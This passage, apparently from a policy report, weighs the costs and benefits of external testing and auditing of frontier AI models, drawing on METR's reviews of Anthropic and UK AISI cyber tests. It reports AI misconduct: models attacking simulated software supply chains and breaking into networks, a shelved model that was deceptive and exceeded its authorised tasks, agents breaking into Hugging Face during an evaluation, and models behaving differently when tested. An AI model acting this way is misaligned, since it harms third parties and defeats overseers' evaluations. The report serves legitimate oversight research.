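| Total cost (C + D) | $70,000 | $5 million |
| Worth testing? | No | Yes |

For the meeting-notes tool, the test costs almost nine times what it is expected to save. Testing it would be worth the cost only if a missed fault could do about $4.4 million of harm. For the general-purpose model, the expected benefit is three times the cost, even though external testers find nothing new in 19 cases out of 20. So far the rule supports proportionate testing, because a requirement that saves money on the general-purpose model would waste it on the meeting-notes tool.

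It also shows what the industry would have to demonstrate for its objections to hold. BSA's confidence in internal teams amounts to a claim that p is small, but in the example p would have to fall below about 1.7% before testing the general-purpose model stopped being worthwhile. If testing also carried a 1% chance of a trade-secret leak that did $200 million of damage, the expected loss would add $2 million, bringing the total cost to $7 million, still less than half the benefit. A company could reply, perhaps rightly, that a leak of its model's weights would do far more damage. But this is a reason to control how testers get access, and a test through an API needn't expose the weights.

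Testers with less access may find less. If API-only access reduced p from 5% to 1.5%, the expected benefit would fall to $4.5 million, less than the test would cost. If a company insisted on narrow access and then complained that outside tests found little, its own restrictions would be part of the reason.

The chance that somebody acts on the results (a) matters just as much. The test of the general-purpose model breaks even when a is 20%. It could easily be that low if the test is purely advisory and the developer may keep the results secret and release the model anyway. A rule that requires testing but no response to the results may then be worth very little.

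The rule leaves out some of the harms and benefits of testing. A false alarm can delay a harmless model, and a clean report can make people trust a dangerous one. But a developer that expects an outsider to check its work may test more carefully itself, and customers may gain from an independent report even if it contains no surprises. The rule's result also depends on whose costs and benefits it counts. The developer usually pays for the test and loses income during a delay, while much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its expected benefit from the test is then $3 million against a cost of $5 million, so an honest developer that looked only at its own accounts would skip a test that saves society $10 million net.

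### The developer estimates its own risk

The rule is as circular as the G7's clause, because somebody has to estimate the risk before the test takes place. That is usually the developer, which knows the model best but also has the most to gain from a low estimate. This is the problem of self-classification, in which the party that a test would check decides whether the test is necessary. If the developer put the harm from a missed fault at $150 million instead of $500 million, the expected benefit of the test would fall to $4.5 million and it could conclude that no test was needed. It could reach that conclusion without lying, because estimates of rare disasters can easily differ by more than a factor of three, and a company that wants to launch on schedule has a reason to prefer the low figure.

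Microsoft's three conditions all have this problem, because the provider itself would judge whether its model adds risk, whether its staff know enough and whether qualified assessors are available. Few providers will also have built a model riskier than any on the market while lacking the staff to assess it. The companies that build the riskiest models tend to employ the most experts, so the condition about lacking expertise would exempt them. A small company may well lack the expertise, but its model will often be no riskier than those already on sale. Even when a provider does meet the conditions, the code would only encourage it to call in outsiders.

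Comparing each model with its predecessors creates another gap. If ten releases in a row each pose 10% more risk than the one before, a provider could say every time that the additional risk isn't "substantial", even though the last model is about 2.6 times as risky as the model that preceded all ten.

Testing by default shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In the numerical example, testing a risky model gains $10 million net, and testing a harmless one loses $5 million. If a model's type is unknown, testing gains money on average when the chance that the model is risky is more than one in three. The developer holds most of the evidence about that chance and has a reason to produce it if testing is the default. If only high-risk models must be tested, the developer benefits from not investigating the risk closely.

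The difference shows in how the two proposals allow for a shortage of assessors. Under Microsoft's conditions, a provider that has found no qualified assessor need not do anything further. Under interface's proposal, it must search for four weeks before it can claim an exemption. Somebody would need to check that the search wasn't half-hearted, but Microsoft's conditions don't require a search that could be checked.

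### Can a regulator or a fixed threshold do the sorting?

Advocates of proportionate testing can fairly reply that a risk-based rule need not let developers classify their own models. A law can set a threshold in advance, or a regulator can decide which models count as high-risk. In a letter to US senators, BSA (2026), whose members now include OpenAI, proposed limiting safety rules for frontier models to those posing "material national security risks", identified by a high compute threshold combined with an evaluation of capabilities.

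The compute threshold removes much of the developer's discretion because it relies on a count of operations rather than an opinion about danger. The capability evaluation restores some of that discretion if the developer runs it, since the developer then helps decide whether it faces the stricter rules. If someone else runs the evaluation, an outsider has already tested the model.

A regulator could do the sorting, but it would need information before release. In the same letter, BSA says that regulators can request documents from a company that may have broken the law, but that providing such information should not become a routine duty. A regulator that has to wait for a suspected violation can't sort new models before release. The G7 code has no regulator, so whoever applies it must use a threshold fixed in advance or rely on the developer's own judgement.

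Testing can be the default for all models above a threshold. Interface's proposal takes this approach, since it covers only the most powerful models. By the one-in-three calculation, this works best when the threshold is accurate. If only one in ten models above it is risky, testing all ten costs $50 million for an expected benefit of $15 million.

A cheaper first check could help with such a mixed group. NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) reports that one commenter in the agency's consultation suggested a "baseline plus" approach, under which every model would have to meet some baseline standard of assurance. Suppose the baseline is a short outside test that costs $300,000, causes no delay, and detects a risky model three times out of four. Screening ten models costs $3 million. Fully testing the risky one when the screen detects it adds $3.75 million on average.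 The expected benefit is $11.25 million, which leaves a net gain of $4.5 million. But a single false alarm would lead to another $5 million test and eliminate that gain, so the short test would have to be good at clearing harmless models as well as catching dangerous ones.

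## What external testers do and what they find that developers miss

The case for outside testing depends largely on how often outsiders find serious faults that developers miss. Nobody has measured this, but several recent assessments give a fair idea of what outsiders can find and what stops them from finding more.

### An assessment step by step

External testing has no standard procedure, though thorough assessments go through roughly the same steps. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice at the end of 2025 and found that evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated one at a time, and that some companies don't name the evaluators they use.

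The developer and the external testers first agree on which risks or claims the testers will examine, in which versions of the model, and for how long. If this scope is narrow, a correct finding can be misleading. An auditor who examines only a company's public chatbot may find it well controlled, although staff use a riskier version internally. Or a company may guard its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

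The developer then gives most evaluators only the access an ordinary customer gets. A few can also compare several versions of the model, switch off its safeguards, or read its chain of thought, the intermediate text in which a model works through a problem. Evaluators also need confidential records, such as incident reports and minutes of release decisions, to check claims about the developer. The developer can reduce the risk of leaks by having evaluators work on its premises or on its own secured laptops.

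In October 2026, Anthropic went further than most developers when it started giving a team from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like access". According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's reason was that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

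Once testers have access, they try to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. They give it tools, vary their instructions, allow it more computation and let it try repeatedly. If a model completes an attack in one attempt out of ten on average, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, and a tester who stopped there would wrongly report that the model can't do it. With thirty attempts, the chance of that mistake falls to about 4%. Testers often remove the model's safeguards, since a refusal would hide what it can do.

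The tests range from fixed sets of questions to red-teaming and long simulated tasks. Some measure what a model can do, and others measure what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran simulations of the second kind on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model attacked simulated open-source software projects in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

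Next, the external testers check their results by looking for mistakes in the set-up and repeating the analysis under different assumptions. They may also rerun some of the developer's tests to see whether they get the same answer. In an audit, they also compare the company's claims with its evidence. For example, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it assessed whether the company had provided adequate information to support each major claim.

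The company then sees a draft and can correct factual errors. It is hard to allow these corrections without also letting the company soften the conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage. Anthropic did neither, and its comments led METR to make minor changes to the wording and method, but not to the conclusions.

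Publication is the last step, and its terms vary by contract. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬. In an assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any finding depended on the missing material. Without that right, readers could not tell whether a report had lost important material.

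### Four levels of assurance

External assessments can differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can conclude | What may escape notice | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; the model through an API, and a few confidential documents | Standard tests of this system revealed no glaring problem | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
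| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside the model, internal records, interviews across the company | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; a full view inside all models, and authority to examine anything | The company's safety claims hold, and it has hidden no major training run | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
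| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company complies, even on the assumption that it would cheat if it could | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment, though a very sophisticated deception could defeat it. Auditors at AAL-4 allow for a well-resourced company that cheats whenever it can, so Brundage and colleagues suggest this level for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. The dates for the two highest levels assume that companies and governments soon invest heavily in the technology.

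Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They would, for example, count a company among the most advanced if, within the past year, it had produced a system no more than three months behind the best of its time. They leave open who should undergo the two higher levels.

The levels also make it possible to combine default and proportionate testing. A rule could require AAL-1 of every frontier developer and AAL-2 only of those that pose the greatest risk. External testing would then be the default, and its depth would be "commensurate to the risks", as the G7 ask. A rule that didn't specify a level would be much weaker, because a developer could satisfy it with three weeks of tests through an API.

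Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) as one of the few early AAL-1 audits. METR worked from both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, which argued that two of the company's models posed a very low risk of sabotage.

### METR at Anthropic: a public claim and the private figures

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much larger undertaking, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than a company assumed in its safety plans.

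The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or about 28 person-weeks, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The internal data included training compute, benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The work resembled AAL-2 in its length and its use of records and interviews, but it covered only one kind of risk.

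METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On METR's main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

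Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private data.

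The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it understated the acceleration. A reader would hardly guess from "not yet" that the company was within a few hundredths of the threshold and might have crossed it. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the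 catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on observations of current ones, so METR's work may not have been the reason.

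METR had found problems in the same part of Anthropic's risk reporting before. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did "not adequately support its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions, and because METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

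In both cases, the outsiders found a fault in what the company had concluded or published that testing the public models would not have revealed. Their work was auditing in the sense used here, and a clause that covers only external testing, as the G7's does, would not have required it.

### The UK's test of two OpenAI models

AISI's December 2026 result comes from a pure test of capability. The institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to find out whether a model could break in without help. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had deliberately left one weak route open in earlier simulations but left none in this one, so a model had to find its own.

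The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Its work on GPT-6.2 Astra began on 10 November and ended on 13 November, before OpenAI released the model.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model broke in | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
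| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate, because they would happen less than one time in twenty if the true rate were below about 78%. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its simulations before.

But AISI did not find something that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", in the model's documentation of 17 November, two weeks before AISI published. Even earlier, when Astra was still an upcoming model, OpenAI had written that it could not rule out that level. AISI's result supports the rating on one criterion, that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

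The outside test, which OpenAI had not designed, therefore confirmed the company's own judgement. Customers and governments no longer have to take OpenAI's word for the rating, and AISI plans to run the same test on other companies' models, which would make them comparable. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI told *The Guardian* it launched the model with tighter safeguards, but OpenAI's statement does not attribute them to AISI's findings.

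*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private tester Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on several sets of hacking tasks. On one set, the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category. Irregular thus measured a large but gradual improvement, whereas AISI measured a jump from complete failure to complete success. Both models also did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, which suggests that human difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model.

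AISI concluded from its work on earlier models that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Developers therefore can't assume that a model is unable to attack networks just because they didn't train it to. This is an argument for bringing in external testers before there is evidence of high risk.

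### Faults that developers fixed

Some government tests have led directly to fixes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) describes how CAISI, the American institute, found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first believed that attackers could not exploit them, but CAISI found a way by combining them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

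In this case, outside testers corrected a specific mistake by competent insiders. CAISI had early access to the product but found the vulnerabilities in the released version, so the example supports outside testing more than it supports testing before release.

Testing started earlier in the second example. AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the company launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and the company responded by making engineering fixes, changing its enforcement and training its filters further.

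Both accounts come from the developer, and a company has little reason to publicise a fault it left unrepaired or a test that found nothing. The accounts show that outsiders can find real faults and that a developer will sometimes act quickly, but not how often either happens.

### When the developer finds the problem itself

OpenAI also provides the best recent evidence for the other side. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. It had planned to release the model that October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks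 it was authorised to do.

In this case, a company in fierce competition gave up a launch because of its own test results. This supports BSA's claim that internal teams can find serious problems. It also counts against the strong version of the conflict-of-interest argument, that a company's testers will nearly always find a reason to release.

However, we can't tell from one cancelled release how many faulty models passed the same tests. OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests itself, so an outsider can't judge whether the standard was strict or the model was so bad that it would have failed any standard. The decision also came two months after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the resulting scrutiny may have made the company more careful than usual.

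The cases suggest that insiders and outsiders are good at different things. OpenAI's staff identified both its models' hacking ability and GPT-6.1 Astra's poor alignment before any outsider had published on them. Outsiders contributed most when they checked a company's reasoning, as METR did, or attacked its defences, as CAISI did. In both tasks, the people who did the original work are badly placed to notice its flaws. This pattern is tentative because it rests on a handful of cases that companies or evaluators chose to publish.

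### What a comparison would need

Measuring how much harm outside testing prevents would require comparing releases that outsiders tested with similar releases that they did not. Counting the incidents in each group would not be enough. Developers tend to submit their most capable models, which may cause more harm even after a good test, and this makes outside testing look less effective than it is. The developers that volunteer may also be the most careful and would have had fewer incidents anyway, which makes testing look more effective than it is. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

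Assigning models to the two groups at random would solve this, but there are too few models. Suppose serious faults come to light after 10% of releases without outside testing, and testing cuts this to 5%. A researcher would need about 430 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The AI Security Institute studied somewhat more than 30 systems in its first two years.

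A cheaper way to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered comes from biologists, who use it to count fish. The internal team and the outsiders search the same model separately, then compare their lists. Suppose the internal team finds 40 faults and the outsiders find 20, of which 16 are also on the internal list. The internal team has then found 80% of what the outsiders found. If it also found 80% of all the model's faults, the model has about 50. The two teams found 44 different faults between them, so about six remain undiscovered.

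These numbers are invented, and the method assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams use the same techniques, they will overlook the same faults, and the estimate will be too low. But the method needs only one model instead of hundreds, and it would measure how much outsiders add. Developers would have to record what they knew before the outsiders arrived and let someone see the list. An international code could include this requirement at little expense.

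### How far to trust a result

Even a well-run test supports only a limited conclusion. AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but warned that the model might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different instructions. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". They show the minimum a model can do, so a success is much more informative than a failure.

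AISI's result has limits in the other direction too. The simulated network was smaller than most real ones and had automated defences but no security staff watching it. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, according to Thesis9. The models still had no passwords, but the test can't show how well they would break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

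Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it. A test that every new model passes can no longer show which models are more dangerous. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even as they improve.

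Length of access varies just as much in audits. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims using only the company's internal report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". The next review, in November, took eleven weeks, but METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. The EU code sets its own terms for testers' time and access.

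Redaction limits what readers can check, even when the auditors have seen the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the report at all, and suggested that Congress read the full version.

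The company has a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a method for faster progress could add to the risk. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement because they can't examine the data. This matters more because METR acknowledges that the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. A regulator or a second auditor could check METR's reasoning without making the data public.

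Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to confirm or refute. If so, an auditor may be able to verify that a company followed its safety plan without learning whether the plan works.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better, or show less ability, than it would in ordinary use. METR raised this concern in its March 2026 review of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, according to an automated summary on the site PulseAugur. METR had an unredacted copy of the report, but reading it could not settle whether the model had behaved differently if the underlying tests were unreliable. Looking inside the model may help, and Brundage and colleagues include this in an AAL-2 audit. An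 outsider who can only send questions through an API is unlikely to notice a difference between test behaviour and ordinary behaviour.

Finally, results go out of date. In its first test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute found that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version with the same name completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by that much about one time in four, so this alone is weak evidence of improvement. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the later version also solved a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, so anyone relying on the first report would have underestimated the model.

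Small changes around a model, such as connecting it to another tool or loosening a filter, can matter as much as new training. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that an audit's conclusions should state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be for conclusions to lapse. A rule that requires testing "before release" therefore has to specify which updates count as a new release, or a developer could have one version tested and sell another.

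## What external testing costs and who bears it

If an update can make an old test worthless, a developer has to pay for testing repeatedly. Besides the tester's fee, each test takes computing and the time of the developer's staff, may delay the release, and puts trade secrets at risk. The fee is the easiest of these to estimate. Delay can cost far more, but no developer has published a figure for it.

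### Fees

Brundage and colleagues give the best estimates for frontier AI. They put an AAL-1 audit at about $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels at several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty and show no calculation.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, including overheads, it would have cost about $280,000. This rough figure is well below the estimate for an AAL-2 audit, but METR examined only one kind of risk. METR's own funders paid for the work.

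Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). If any of them discloses its fees, researchers will be able to rely less on estimates of what audits cost.

Government contracts give some prices for related work, but not for testing a single model. Bidders quoted about £64,000 for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a British contract to review methods. The EU's AI Office set aside €9.08 million for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the budget for two of the contract's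 six parts: €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and €2 million for cyber attacks. SecureBio (2026) is part of the group that won the first of these. The EU money pays for risk workshops and for developing tests.

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that checking an average high-risk system would cost the supplier €3,000 to €7,500, roughly 2% to 4% of the system's assumed price of €170,000. The Commission had products such as hiring software in mind and made the estimate years before anyone had applied the rules. It is of little use for estimating what it would cost to have external testers spend months inside a frontier developer.

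The yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are a closer comparison, but the auditors' fees do not seem to be public. Nineteen providers published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the auditors for their apparent reluctance to assess systemic risks meaningfully, so even if the fees were known, they might not show what a thorough audit costs. The platforms also pay the Commission to supervise them. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission gathered €58m in fees for supervising digital platforms*, gives a total of €58.2 million, which would average about €2.3 million for each of the 25 designated platforms.

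The best measurements of what external checks cost come from American financial audits. Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires many listed companies to have an outside auditor check their internal controls over financial reporting. Auditors don't bill for this work separately, so GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, looked at 98 companies that had lost their exemption from the rule (*Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, 2025). Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all listed companies.

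### Computing and staff time

Computing can be a tiny part of the cost of external testing. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's simulated network cost $168, so a dozen runs cost about $2,000, but the institute had spent five months building the network.

Testing costs more when it covers more models and tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. It ran each combination once, which is a weak test of reliability. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites an example in which an agent's success rate was 60% on a single run but 25% when a task counted only if the agent completed it in all eight attempts. Running every combination eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model.

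A company that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model can easily afford external testing, but a university group often can't. Developers can help by giving testers free use of their models, as Anthropic did for METR. The tester then saves money but depends on the developer's goodwill to do the work.

Nobody has published a figure for the time a developer's staff spend on an AI audit. Financial audits suggest that this time may cost developers about as much as the auditor's fee. GAO calculated from a 2013 survey that auditors' fees made up almost half of what companies spent complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A later survey put average internal costs at about $700,000 for companies with one location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. These figures may be too low, because companies don't always record the hours their staff spend answering auditors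 and finding documents.

### One fee for two developers

A fixed fee is a heavier burden for a smaller developer. The table compares a developer that spends $10 billion a year with one that spends $20 million. The AAL-1 fee is the midpoint of the estimated range. For the AAL-3 fee, we take "several million" to mean three million.

| Audit | Fee | Share of $10 billion | Share of $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
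| AAL-1 | $450,000 | 0.0045% | 2.25% |
| AAL-2 | $1 million | 0.01% | 5% |
| AAL-3 | $3 million a year | 0.03% | 15% |

Any of these fees would be minor for the large developer. If staff time costs as much as the fee, an AAL-1 audit would cost the small developer $900,000, or 4.5% of its budget, which could pay three or four engineers for a year. That is a serious expense, but the company could probably survive it. An AAL-3 audit would take 30% of the budget, which few companies of that size could survive.

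The table probably overstates the burden on the small developer, because a company with one model and a few dozen staff gives an auditor less to examine. Financial audit fees also rise with company size, although more slowly than revenue.

### Delay

The EU code treats 20 business days (four weeks) as enough for most evaluations. Some developers now release models more often than every four weeks. On 18 November 2026, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

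Suppose a developer has four models ready over seven weeks, on business days 0, 12, 23 and 35. A full outside test takes 20 business days and costs $450,000.

| Arrangement | Delay to each model, in business days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full test of every model by one team | 20, 28, 37, 45 | $1.8 million |
| Full test of every model by two teams | 20, 20, 20, 20 | $1.8 million |
| The same, but testing starts 20 days before each model is ready | None | $1.8 million |
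| Full test of the first model, two-day automated check of the others | 20, 8, 2, 2 | About $560,000 |

With one testing team, the delays grow because each model has to wait until the previous one has been tested. A second team is enough to stop the delays from growing. The delay disappears if outside testers can begin on a nearly finished version while the developer prepares the launch, but somebody then has to confirm that the released version is essentially the one they tested.

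The last row shows what happens when only material changes need a full test. It assumes that the three later models are minor updates and that each automated check costs $36,000, the price of the repeated benchmark runs above. The second model is ready on day 12 but can't be released until day 20, because its safety case depends on the test of the first. This saves more than two-thirds of the cost. The EU code exempts similar models in much the same way.

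The saving depends on the updates being minor, but models released a few weeks apart can differ a great deal. An automated check by an outsider would limit the developer's discretion, because a jump in the scores could trigger the full test.

A large developer could afford the fees for testing every model. At the pace in the example, it would release about 22 models a year and pay roughly $10 million, or 0.1% of a $10 billion budget. Sales lost to delays are a bigger problem. Suppose a new model would raise the sales of a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue by 5%. A delay of 20 business days would then cost it about $38 million in sales, around 85 times the fee for one test. In the earlier cost-benefit example, testing the general-purpose model was expected to save $15 million, and the delay cost $4 million. If the delay cost $38 million instead, the test would no longer be worthwhile.

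This example overstates the loss to society, because customers can keep using the old model and many who leave will buy a similar one from a competitor. The developer also loses less if its rivals have to wait too, so it may prefer a rule that binds everyone to a voluntary code that its rivals can ignore. Still, the example shows why a rule-maker should care more about when testing starts than about what testers charge.

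### Protecting trade secrets

BSA objects to external testing partly because it could expose trade secrets. Nobody has published an estimate of what a leak from AI testing would cost, or a count of past leaks, so the size of this risk is unknown.

Deeper audits have higher fees, and they also carry a higher risk of leaks because testers get more access. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who works for several AI companies could carry information from one to another, and that export controls may prevent foreign staff from seeing certain material.

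Other industries have ways of protecting confidential information that outsiders need to examine. When one company considers buying another, it often sends a "clean team" into a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space where the team studies confidential data. The team's members stay out of decisions in which the information would give their employer an unfair advantage. An AI developer could also divide an audit so that the people who examine its cybersecurity never see its training methods. Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks, and a professional body could bar those who break the rules.

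A more technical method is to run the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, so that the testers never see the model's weights and the developer never sees the questions. The questions are kept secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. The non-profit OpenMined has tried the method with Anthropic and AISI, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

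These methods make a leak less likely but don't rule it out, since auditors remember what they have read. The precautions also cost money, and there is no published figure for that cost either.

### Do mandates favour large companies?

NetChoice (2026), a trade association, told Illinois legislators that compliance burdens hurt startups more than large incumbents, which can absorb them more easily. It also argued that money developers spend on compliance can't go to capabilities or safety research. It gave no cost figures, and its argument about startups fits Illinois poorly because the state's rules cover only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A $1 million audit would cost any of those developers less than 0.2% of revenue. The argument is much stronger against a rule with no size threshold.

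Sarbanes-Oxley shows that such a rule can cost small companies more relative to their revenue. According to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, an early GAO report found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor attestation requirement in 2010, and two years later it exempted many newly listed ones for up to five years. The American securities regulator now proposes to exempt about 60% of the companies still subject to the requirement, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*.

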